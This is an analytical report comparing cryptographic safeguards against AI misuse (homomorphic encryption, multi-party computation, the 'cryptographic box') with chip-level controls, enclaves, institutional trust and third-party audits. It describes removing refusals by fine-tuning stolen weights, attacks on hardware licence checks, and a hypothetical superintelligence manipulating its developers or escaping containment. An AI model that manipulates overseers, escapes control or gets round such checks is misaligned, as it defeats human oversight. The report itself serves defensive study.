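# Hardware control, institutional trust and verification as alternatives to cryptographic safeguards for AI

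## What the safeguards must prevent, and the kinds of guarantee on offer

People can misuse a powerful AI system to cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or developing weapons. Two families of safeguards aim to prevent this. Cryptographic safeguards depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. Examples include encryption that hides a model from thieves and a mathematical proof that a developer ran a certain test. The other family relies on control of the specialised chips that AI needs, trust in the organisations that hold the models, and checks by outsiders. Many proposals combine the two.

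### How a model is made, and where misuse enters

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units are connected. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. During pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding wanted outputs and penalising unwanted ones, and they use this stage to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Before release they often add software around the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful questions and answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds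 of millions of dollars and takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run a model.

Training produces a file. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the largest models reach terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to spot. But anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

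Misuse can enter this process at several points, most familiarly through the public service. There the model stays on the developer's machines, so the developer can filter users' requests, look for patterns in them and close accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said that it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system under the company's supervision.

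A thief who copies the weights escapes that supervision. The stolen model runs on the thief's own machines, without the filter or the account records, and the thief can fine-tune it to remove the refusals. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats publication as a particularly severe case because nobody can reverse it and no safeguards remain afterwards. But running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes expertise and resources, so the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Protecting a closed model also does little to keep people from a task that an open-weight model performs just as well. CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot says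 its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the top closed models overall but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

Anyone with enough compute, bought or rented, can train a new model, or run a stolen or downloaded one at scale, without relying on anyone else's AI service.

Insiders and governments are harder to classify, because they may already be inside the safeguard. An employee with the right access could copy the weights, switch off a filter or hand over a password. A government may steal a model, compel a developer to hand one over, or misuse one it already holds. It may also abuse the safeguards themselves. Ansari reports a warning by the policy researchers Sastry and colleagues that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could use tools such as chip registries for their own ends.

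### What cryptography offers

Encryption scrambles data so that nobody without the key can learn anything meaningful from it. A digital signature shows who issued a piece of data and that nobody has changed it since, but according to the *digital signature* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, it does not keep the data confidential. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, according to NIST, so an inspector can use hashes to check that the model in service is the one that passed a test.

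Ordinary encryption has a gap. It protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, observes that many breaches by hackers and insiders happen in that window. Several newer techniques address the gap or build on the same mathematics:

- Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it. In the notation of NIST's *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)*, if *c* = Enc(*m*) and *c′* = Eval(*c*, *f*), then Dec(*c′*) = *f*(*m*): a client can send 6 and 7 in encrypted form, have a server multiply them unseen, and decrypt the answer, 42.
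- Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is, in the definition of the British data protection regulator in ICO's *Secure multiparty computation (SMPC)*, a set of rules by which two or more parties jointly process their combined information without any of them having to share all of its own. Hospitals could use it to train a model on their pooled patient records while each keeps its records from the others.
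- A threshold key is a key split among several holders, of whom a set number must cooperate before anyone can use it. NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* gives the purpose as distributing trust, so that no single operator becomes a critical point of failure.
- A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, as NIST explains. A developer could in principle prove that a secret model achieved a certain score on a test and keep the weights secret.

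FHE and MPC remain too slow for many heavy workloads, the training of advanced models among them.

All of these techniques depend on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that nobody can solve certain mathematical problems in practical time. Such a belief can turn out to be wrong, or a new kind of machine can make the problems solvable. *Next steps in preparing for post-quantum cryptography*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that a large general-purpose quantum computer would leave most traditional public-key cryptography open to attack, and that nobody can predict when such a computer might exist.

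A cryptographic safeguard can fail even when its mathematics is sound, because people have to hold the keys. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes such a failure in the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body for cryptography researchers. Three trustees each held part of the key that would decrypt the votes, and the system required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual ballots or fix the outcome. One trustee lost his part. The encryption worked as intended, so nobody could count the votes without the missing part, and the association had to void the election.

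heise online's *WTF* reports that the remedy was a key that any two of three trustees can use, along with written instructions for the trustees. The lower threshold also makes it easier for corrupt trustees to read the votes. Suppose, for illustration, that each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing a key part and a 1% chance of being corrupt. If all three parts are needed, the election fails about 3% of the time, and corrupt trustees can read the votes one time in a million. If two are enough, the chance of failure drops to about 0.03%, but the chance that corrupt trustees can read the votes rises to the same 0.03%, roughly three hundred times what it was. Cryptography lets the association choose between these risks with some precision, but it does not make the trustees careful or honest.

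The same goes for systems that their promoters call "trustless". *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), a NIST guide to the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, lists what users of such a ledger still have to trust: the algorithms, the developers of the software, and most of the other users not to collude in secret. An AI safeguard also requires trust in the factory that builds the chip and puts secret keys into it, and in whoever writes the rule that the chip enforces. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a developer ran a particular safety filter on every request, but people who understand the filter and the misuse have to judge whether the filter catches the requests that matter.

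### The alternatives

Hardware control means restricting, monitoring or checking the use of AI chips. Ansari gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because a state can refuse to license chip sales. It is also quantifiable, because engineers can count the arithmetic operations that go into a model. Some controls are administrative, such as export rules, and others sit in or near the chip. Location verification checks where a chip is, usually from how fast it answers a signal. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed area of a processor that keeps code and data from the machine's owner. Attestation is a chip's signed report identifying itself and the code it is running. The most ambitious proposals would seal a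 second chip, called a guarantee processor, in with the AI chip to check or enforce compliance with rules on its use.

Institutional trust means relying on an organisation to behave as promised because of its incentives, rules and legal liability. Much of the current protection against misuse relies on it. For example, when accounts on Anthropic's service were involved in weapons-related work, Anthropic itself found the misuse, decided how to respond and announced that it had banned the accounts.

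In third-party verification, an independent body checks claims that others rely on. An auditor may read a developer's records, test a model or inspect a data centre. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Regulators have made little use of such checks for compute so far. Ansari compared rules adopted by the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, one of which the United States has since revoked, and found that all three relied on figures reported by companies and that none had set up an independent technical means of checking them. In practice, such rules rely on institutional trust.

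These approaches overlap. An auditor is an institution that somebody has to trust, and a chip uses cryptography to sign its attestation.

### What a chooser has to settle first

Anyone choosing a safeguard has to name the act it should prevent and the people likely to attempt it before judging how strong it is. Encrypting the weights on a disk helps against a burglar but does nothing against a paying customer who asks the running model for help with a weapon. Filters on a public service help against that customer but not against the burglar.

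The evidence a safeguard must provide also depends on who has to be convinced. A developer protecting its own weights only has to satisfy its own security staff, who can inspect everything. A national regulator sees less but has legal powers, and can often use the billing records that cloud companies already keep. Rival states have neither inside knowledge nor a court to appeal to. Each will suspect that the other's records are false, so they need evidence they can check without trusting each other. A safeguard that works as intended can still fail to reassure a rival state that has no way to verify it.

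A safeguard can aim to prevent an act, detect it or deter it. Prevention makes the act impossible or very difficult, as with a chip that will not run without a valid licence. Detection leaves the act possible but reveals it, preferably early. Deterrence relies on potential offenders expecting to be caught and punished, so it requires some detection, a way to identify the offender, and an offender with something to lose.

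Detection is often enough where the harm builds slowly or where someone can still undo it. It is a poor substitute for prevention once weights have leaked, since nobody can recall the copies. Slowing a theft gives defenders more chances to notice it before it succeeds. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme to lengthen the time a covert theft of weights requires from minutes and hours to days and years. For example, a thief can copy a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits) over a connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two hours. If monitoring forces the thief to send the data covertly at only 100 kilobits per second, the same copy takes about two and a half years. The theft remains possible, but the model may be out of date before the copy is complete.

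Deterrence has strong support among practitioners when the thief is a state. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked highest for importance. That ranking reflects the views of a small group of specialists and is not evidence that deterrence works. The reasoning behind it is that these attackers have more resources than any single company can defend against, so the company's government has to discourage them by threatening consequences. That threat would do little to deter a group that expects never to be identified.

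### Three tiers of adversary

Ansari argues that calling a chip "tamper-proof" means nothing until one says who is tampering, and sorts adversaries into three tiers by what they can do to a chip in their possession. Proposals for hardware control often use the word as if a chip either had that property or lacked it.

Commercial actors make up the lowest tier. They want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties, and they mostly attack the chip's logic rather than its silicon. They may modify the firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, if the chip does not check it properly at start-up. They may also rearrange their computations so that monitoring software misclassifies AI training, or exploit a mistake in how the chip validates a licence. Known techniques can in principle stop these attacks, and chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have several of them in some form. But Nvidia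 designed those features to protect customers who share a cloud machine from one another, and they do not protect the chip against physical attack.

Well-resourced non-state actors, working from countries that tolerate them, can physically attack selected chips. They can use commercially available tools to measure a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions while it uses a secret key, and work out the key from those measurements. They can also disturb the chip's voltage at the right moment to make a licence check give the wrong result or a usage counter miscount.

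States have laboratories built for analysing failed semiconductors. Their engineers can remove a chip's packaging, probe its circuits with microscopic needles and rewire them with a focused beam of ions. Each chip has to be worked on individually, so it is implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of them. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the graver danger, because a state that plants a hidden weakness during design, manufacturing or packaging can compromise every chip in a production run.

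The standard of protection depends on the tier of adversary. Against commercial and non-state actors, tampering only has to cost more than compliance. Against states, Ansari settles for tamper-evident hardware, which reveals interference but may not prevent it, and compares this to how the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear commitments. Such hardware is useful only if somebody is allowed in to inspect it. The tiers are one engineer's reading of the published literature, and as of April 2026 nobody had manufactured the most ambitious of the chip designs, let alone attacked one in a laboratory.

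This scheme has no separate tier for insiders, but they do appear in a five-level scale for protecting weights, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* adopts from earlier work. A system can probably stop amateurs at level 1, most opportunistic professionals at level 2, criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3, most standard operations by the leading cyber powers at level 4, and most of those powers' top-priority operations at level 5. The two scales measure different things, so a developer can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a chip that would withstand attack in a state laboratory offers little protection if an employee can copy the weights from the server next to it.

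## Working out what cryptography can guarantee and what it costs

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) can in principle keep a model's weights encrypted even while the model runs, so an employee who copied them would gain little. The most ambitious plan for using FHE, the cryptographic box, would also prevent anyone, including the developer, from using a model until it had passed a safety test.

### The cryptographic box

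The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the idea in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). Christiano had a different danger in mind from misuse by people, namely an AI far more intelligent than its makers that would do harm itself if it could affect the world at all. In the thought experiment, developers have such an AI, nicknamed Hal, and want it to design a successor that is demonstrably safe. They cannot simply read what Hal writes, because the text might manipulate them. Cutting the computer off from every network is not obviously enough either. Any computer gives off heat and radio waves, and Christiano found it hard to say what a superintelligence might do with them. So the developers proceed as follows:

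1. They generate a public key, which encrypts data and allows computing on the encrypted data, and a secret key, which decrypts it. They keep the secret key well away from the machine that will run Hal.
2. They encrypt Hal's code with the public key, along with the information Hal may need, and run the program in encrypted form.
3. Hal writes the code of a proposed successor to an encrypted output channel.
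4. The developers delete Hal.
5. Still under encryption, they run an automatic safety test on the proposed code. The result is a single encrypted bit, pass or fail, and they decrypt only that bit.
6. If the code fails, they stop. If it passes, they run the successor under encryption and decrypt only its output.

The security argument works by contradiction. If the encryption is sound, nobody without the secret key can efficiently distinguish the encrypted forms of two programs of the same length. Suppose that Hal, while running encrypted, could produce a detectable effect that a harmless program would not, such as a pattern in the computer's radio emissions. An observer could then tell Hal from the harmless program by watching the computer, which would break the encryption. So if the encryption is sound, Hal cannot produce such an effect.

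That conclusion depends on the hardness assumption behind the encryption and on the secret key staying secret. Christiano warned that computations with the key can leak traces of it as radiation. As extreme precautions, he suggested doing those computations on a quantum computer or destroying the key. If the key were destroyed, extracting the final message would require a further cryptographic technique.

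Later writers simplified the plan. Developers would carry out training, safety training and testing under encryption, then decrypt the model if it passed. If it failed, they would delete it and learn only that it had failed. This version suits the problem of misuse better. The test could check whether the model gives useful help with a list of weapons tasks, and a thief who broke in during training would find only scrambled data. But once the developers decrypt the model, a thief can copy and alter it like any other file. To guard against that, the developers would have to keep the model encrypted during use, decrypt only its answers, and pay for encrypted computing on every request.

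The people who run the box may also want to cheat. FHE hides data but does not show that a server performed the right computation, as *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* points out. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, so an operator could skip the test and hand over an encrypted "pass". Preventing this requires a zero-knowledge proof on top of the encryption. A developer could also keep submitting dangerous models until one passes. If the test wrongly passes each dangerous model with an independent 1% chance, a developer who submits 100 of them has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

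### Splitting the key and the work

Whoever holds the secret key to the simple box can open it at any time. Critics add that a working box concentrates power, because the people who hold the key and run the test decide whether and when anyone can use a very capable system.

A threshold key combined with secure multi-party computation (MPC) would spread that power. The key is divided among, say, nine institutions from different countries, any five of which can decrypt. The nine also divide the code and data and use MPC for the training and testing, so that none sees the whole process. They could run the computers themselves or leave that to a separate group. Using a separate group is harder to coordinate, but it also makes it harder for one bloc to control everything.

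An ordinary threshold key can ensure that a model is decrypted only when five institutions agree, but it can't control why they agree. If five of them decide to decrypt a model that failed its test, the key will let them. The rule "decrypt only if it passes" therefore depends on the key-holders keeping their word, so their incentives and legal duties matter as much as they would without any encryption.

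### The price of computing on encrypted data

In 2024, critics of the box estimated that FHE takes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much computation as ordinary computing. If a chatbot normally needs ten seconds to write an answer of 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), the same answer would take between about three hours and four months under FHE. A training run that used $100 million of compute would cost between $100 billion and $100 trillion, and the upper figure is close to what the world economy produces in a year. Running everything through MPC as well, as in the split version, would multiply the cost by roughly another hundred.

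The same critics also give a more pessimistic formula, in which the computing FHE requires is roughly λ⁴ · 2^L. Here λ is a security setting, typically 128, and L is the depth of the computation, meaning the number of operations that must run one after another. A large model needs thousands of operations in sequence, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits. If the formula were right, no improvement in chips could make the box practical.

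But the formula does not describe FHE as it exists. The encryption adds a little random noise to the data, and every operation on the encrypted data increases the noise. Homeland Security Today's *DARPA Launches DPRIVE* explains that too much noise makes the data unrecoverable, and that a procedure called bootstrapping reduces the noise but takes a massive amount of computing. In *Introduction to Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distinguishes "somewhat homomorphic" schemes, which allow only a limited number of multiplications, from fully homomorphic ones, which allow any number. With bootstrapping, a computation twice as deep needs about twice as many noise resets, so the work required does not double with every extra step.

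The critics' own example supports this. They report that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds. Even a compact circuit for this multiplication has around 30 steps in sequence, so the formula, taken at face value, gives 2²⁸ × 2³⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. A processor that performs a billion operations a second would need nine years. The reported nine seconds fit a simpler calculation, in which the multiplication breaks down into about 6,000 elementary logic gates that each take about 1.5 milliseconds under encryption.

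So the case against the box has to rest on the overhead per operation, which varies a great deal. An encrypted multiplication that takes nine seconds, compared with roughly one nanosecond unencrypted, is nine billion times slower, far above the critics' own range. Schemes that pack thousands of numbers into one encrypted message and process them together have a much lower overhead per number. The critics think that several breakthroughs in algorithms and chips together might bring the factor down to between 10 and 100. At 10, the $100 million training run would cost $1 billion. A rich developer could afford that, but the critics doubt that anyone would voluntarily pay ten times as much as competitors who did without the box. Enclaves are a substitute with a lower overhead, often between 20% and 100%, but they require trust in the chip.

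A thousandfold increase in compute is less of an obstacle when only a small part of the computation is encrypted. Suppose a government wants to screen a model's answers against a list of dangerous substances without showing the developer the list. If the screening program normally needs a thousandth of the model's compute, and encryption multiplies that by 1,000, the compute needed for each answer doubles. If encryption multiplies it by a million, each answer would take about a thousand times as much compute as before. These estimates are at least two years old, so a developer considering such a scheme would have to time the actual program under encryption.

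### Using several parties in place of FHE

Terrisse (2026), in *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, replies that FHE was the wrong tool. MPC on its own can hide a program from the computers that run it, adds far less overhead, and needs no hardness assumption in the version Terrisse recommends. Two groups independently discovered such protocols in the 1980s.

The method splits each number into shares. Suppose the secret number is 5. Its owner picks a random straight line that has height 5 at *x* = 0, say *y* = 5 + 3*x*. Alice receives the height at *x* = 1, which is 8, Bob the height at *x* = 2, which is 11, and Charlie the height at *x* = 3, which is 14. A single point is compatible with every possible secret, so none of the three learns anything, however powerful their computers are. Any two of them together can draw the line and read off the 5. (Real systems use a finite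 set of numbers that wraps around, so that the size of a share gives nothing away.)

The parties can also compute with their shares. Suppose another owner has shared the number 2 along the line *y* = 2 + 4*x*, as 6, 10 and 14. To add the two secrets, each party adds its two shares. The results, 14, 21 and 28, lie on a line whose height at *x* = 0 is 7, the sum of the secrets. To multiply the secrets, each party multiplies its two shares. The results, 48, 110 and 196, lie on a parabola whose height at *x* = 0 is 10, the product.

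Three points determine a parabola, but not the higher-degree curve that another multiplication would produce. After each multiplication, the parties therefore turn the parabola back into a line. To do this, they add a random number that none of them knows, reveal only the total, and then subtract the random number using their shares of it. This step requires them to exchange messages. Addition and multiplication are enough to build any program.

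Terrisse tested the protocol on the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation that can in principle carry out any computation. The protected version ran three times slower than the unprotected one. That figure is a poor guide to the slowdown for a large AI model, because the prototype kept all three parties' shares on one machine. In practice, the computers have to be far apart so that no stray signal carries shares from one to another. Researchers have demonstrated such leaks over 87.5 metres, and Terrisse recommends at least a kilometre. The parties must exchange messages once for each layer of multiplications. If a model needed 10,000 layers per token, signals travelling at the speed of light would add a thirtieth of a second per token at one kilometre, and about seven minutes if the computers were on opposite sides of the Earth.

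Results for heavier workloads are also much less encouraging. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* agrees that MPC is generally faster than FHE, but cites a 2021 estimate that training a moderate-sized image-recognition network could take years under a three-party protocol that assumes most parties are honest. In theory the slowdown is a fixed multiple, but it can be large. In Jana, a database that used a related form of secret sharing, complicated queries ran up to 10,000 times slower than normal.

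The protocol also needs at least three parties, because two computers using it without hardness assumptions cannot run arbitrary programs. Terrisse assumes that all parties follow the protocol, each has its own source of randomness, and each pair shares a private, authenticated channel. No two of the three may pool their shares, because two points determine the line. Larger groups can tolerate more collusion, and with five parties, any two can pool their shares and still learn nothing. The original protocols include extra steps to guard against parties who break the rules, which add to the overhead.

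Terrisse had earlier hoped to avoid relying on several parties. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) described a form of FHE that needed no hardness assumption and would make programs at most three times slower, but it required a quantum computer. Terrisse later found that the scheme leaked information about the program and withdrew the proposal. The MPC version remains, and its security depends on how three organisations behave rather than on a mathematical assumption.

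### Proving that a model ran as claimed

Many users and regulators want to know that a developer ran the model it said it would run, and do not need to hide the computation from the machine that performs it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that organisations are fairly often suspected of running a different program from the one they claim. A cryptographic proof can settle that question. The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights. For each answer, it then produces a zero-knowledge proof that a model with this hash, given this input, yields this output.

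Checking a proof takes much less computation than repeating the work it proves. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model, illustrates why. Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and columns, takes 10¹² multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed result *C*, a checker picks a random column of numbers *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes only 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, about 3,000 times fewer, and a wrong *C* almost never passes. Proof systems extend such random checks to whole programs and compress them into a short message.

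The developer has to do the extra computation needed to generate proofs, but sampling can reduce it. The developer publishes a hash of every answer as it goes out, and the checker later picks some answers at random and demands proofs for those. If the developer used the wrong model for 1% of answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of revealing it. If proving an answer takes 10,000 times as much computation as generating it, the 300 proofs would take as much as three million answers, which would be manageable for a service that handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. Sampling works badly against rare violations, though, and a single one may be enough to give a favoured customer what they need. If the developer switched off the safety filter for one request in a million, the same 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of detecting it.

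A proof of training would require the developer to commit to the training data, the starting weights and the training program, and to prove that every change to the weights followed from them. Training on one token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, so proving a whole run on 10 trillion tokens would take about 60 billion times as much work as proving a single answer of 500 tokens. Proposals for countries to check each other's training mostly rely on methods that need less computation, such as replaying parts of the run.

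### What no proof settles

Allen and colleagues distinguish a person's intention from the program meant to carry it out, using the example of a car that should stop at stop signs. A proof can establish that the car's program ran correctly on the camera's images, but not that the program recognises stop signs. Similarly, cryptography can show that a weather report came from a particular website without showing that the report is accurate.

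Whether the cryptographic box keeps people safe depends mostly on the safety test. When a commenter argued that the box was bound to have some overlooked hole, Christiano answered that the weak point was the test, not the quarantine. Another commenter doubted that any available method of proof could certify a finished mind handed over by a hostile superintelligence, because such methods were meant to preserve good intentions that trusted builders had put in from the start. One reply was that checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the AI could be made to supply the proof. That helps only if someone can first formally define "safe".

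Tests for misuse are less demanding, since a developer can list the weapons tasks to try. But a model may fail a task under one wording and succeed under another. It may also lack an ability when tested that a small amount of fine-tuning would give it. Encryption makes both problems harder to find, because nobody can look inside the model to see why it failed the tasks.

A permitted answer can also do harm. Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), imagines a hostile genie that can speak only through a filter. If a question has exactly one correct answer and the filter can verify it, the genie can only answer or refuse. If 1,000 different answers would pass, the genie's choice among them gives it about ten bits of influence over what happens next. With human misusers, the difficulty is the purpose of the question, since the same text on growing a virus may serve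 a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. Someone can also split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions whose answers each pass the filter.

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) deal with this difficulty by assuming that people can write rules which, if fully enforced, keep critical systems safe from foreseeable risks. They propose a device between an AI system and the machinery it controls, such as a car's brakes and steering. The device checks every command against the rules and replaces forbidden commands with safe ones, while digital signatures protect the rules and the device's software from alteration. The formal guarantee depends on that assumption and does not cover physical attacks on the hardware. People may be able to write such rules for a car's brakes, but rules for what a chatbot may tell a chemist are much harder to write.

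### How hard the underlying problems are

Wang and colleagues also argue that even an AI of unlimited intelligence could break the cryptography only by trying every possible key. They calculate that if eight billion people each contributed a 128-core processor testing three billion keys per second per core, the search for a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. An attacker does not have to try every key if the underlying problem has a weakness, and Wang and colleagues themselves say that their guarantee holds only while the hardness assumptions remain valid. Their examples include factoring large numbers and elliptic-curve problems, both of which a large quantum computer could solve without searching through the keys.

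Events in July 2026 showed that a cryptographic scheme can weaken while its keys stay the same length. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), it cuts the work of recovering a key in the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that would take less than five minutes instead of almost 600 years. The model found and verified the attack in about 60 hours. The larger versions remain impractical to break, although the estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸. The other attack works only on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, with fewer rounds of scrambling. Neither attack affects systems in use,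 and no published attack makes it practical to recover a key from full 256-bit AES.

The results of November 2026 matter more for the cryptographic box, because FHE relies on the same family of problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The main problem in lattice cryptography, learning with errors (LWE), is to find secret numbers from a long list of equations whose results are all slightly wrong. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough to find them. Plain LWE needs a large table of random coefficients. With 256 unknowns and 256 equations, the table has 65,536 entries. The structured variants Ring-LWE and Module-LWE build the table from a repeating pattern, so 256 numbers can determine all 65,536. This makes encryption much faster but also gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

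On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results found by an unreleased Claude model. The main one presents a quantum algorithm that solves some Ring-LWE and Module-LWE problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. Such an algorithm can be useless at ordinary sizes but faster than older attacks at very large ones. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). At *n* = 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one 2⁵¹². At *n* = 32,768, the old attack takes 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ steps and the new one 2³³⁷⁵.

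The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, assessed the result the same day. It looked mainly at ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two US standards that rely on structured lattices. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the panel found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards, and that the new attack needs more computation than the best attacks already known. The panel expects refinements soon. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. The panel recommended continuing the move to the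 new standards, because delay would prolong reliance on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

These assurances do not automatically extend to FHE. The new attack's advantage grows mainly with *n*, the size of each structured block. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by using more blocks. FHE schemes must leave room for the noise that builds up during a computation, which weakens the encryption. Designers compensate with a larger *n*, typically in the thousands or tens of thousands. If security against quantum computers grows more slowly with *n* than they believed, raising *n* restores less security than they expected. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports Buterin's view that the efficient FHE schemes BFV and CKKS are affected, while GSW, a very slow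 scheme that relies on plain LWE, is not.

None of this is a practical attack on FHE. Mallory Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) makes the general point that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a system built on it. A developer relying on FHE would need an estimate of the computing resources required to attack the exact scheme and sizes they use, which the figures for ML-KEM don't provide. Besides the quantum algorithm, IT-Administrator mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential.

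False alarms happen too. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for certain LWE problems. Smart pointed out at the time, in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, that both the new standards and FHE rest on LWE. Other researchers found an error in Chen's proof within about a week. In the 2026 case, Anthropic itself lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Moving FHE to unstructured lattices would rest it on a safer assumption but add much more overhead.

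Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes the Review Group's general advice to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and to design systems in which engineers can replace one scheme quickly. Combining schemes is fairly easy for key exchange, where two unrelated schemes each produce a key, the system mixes the keys, and an attacker has to break both schemes. FHE allows no equally simple combination because the server has to compute on the encrypted data itself. Replacing a broken scheme also doesn't protect copies already stolen. A thief can store encrypted weights and wait for a better attack, so the encryption has to hold for as long as the model would be dangerous if decrypted.

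Terrisse's protocol would remain secure despite any advance in attacks on lattice-based cryptography, because a single share contains no information about the secret. But it needs private channels between the parties, and over ordinary networks those channels rely on conventional encryption and its hardness assumptions. Terrisse prefers a single, heavily guarded cable between each pair of sites, which makes the protocol depend on physical security.

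## Enforcing rules inside the chip

Running a model on encrypted weights would be too expensive for most developers. An enclave is a cheaper compromise, because the chip decrypts the weights inside the enclave and runs the model there at close to full speed. Engineers have proposed building further controls into chips, such as making a chip stop working without a licence. All of these controls are weaker against an attacker who has physical access to the chip.

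### Running a model in an enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for three parties that do not trust each other: a developer with a secret model, a customer with private questions, and a cloud company that owns the machines. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.) With Nvidia's chips, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The chipmaker gives each chip an identity. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into the chip during manufacture, and no software can read it.
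2. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them with the cloud company, but keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
3. When the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of each piece of software that loads, from the start-up code to the program that will run the model.
4. The processor seals off a region of memory that even the operating system cannot read, and disables the tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run.
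5. The program in the enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs a report that contains the hashes and the temporary public key. This is the attestation.
6. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the weights key with the temporary public key, so that only the program in the enclave can open it.
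7. The program decrypts the weights and runs the model. The customer can check a similar report and encrypt each question so that only the enclave can read it.

A cloud employee who copies the disk gets only an encrypted file. The developer can also include a safety filter in the approved program. If an operator removes the filter, the program's hash changes, and the key service withholds the key.

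The enclave protects whatever program the developer approved, even if a bug in it leaks the weights, so people have to read the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party audit it and using a build process that anyone can repeat, so that each party can compile the program and confirm that its copy matches the one in use. When someone finds a flaw, the developer has to withdraw approval from the old version, or an attacker can load that version and receive the key.

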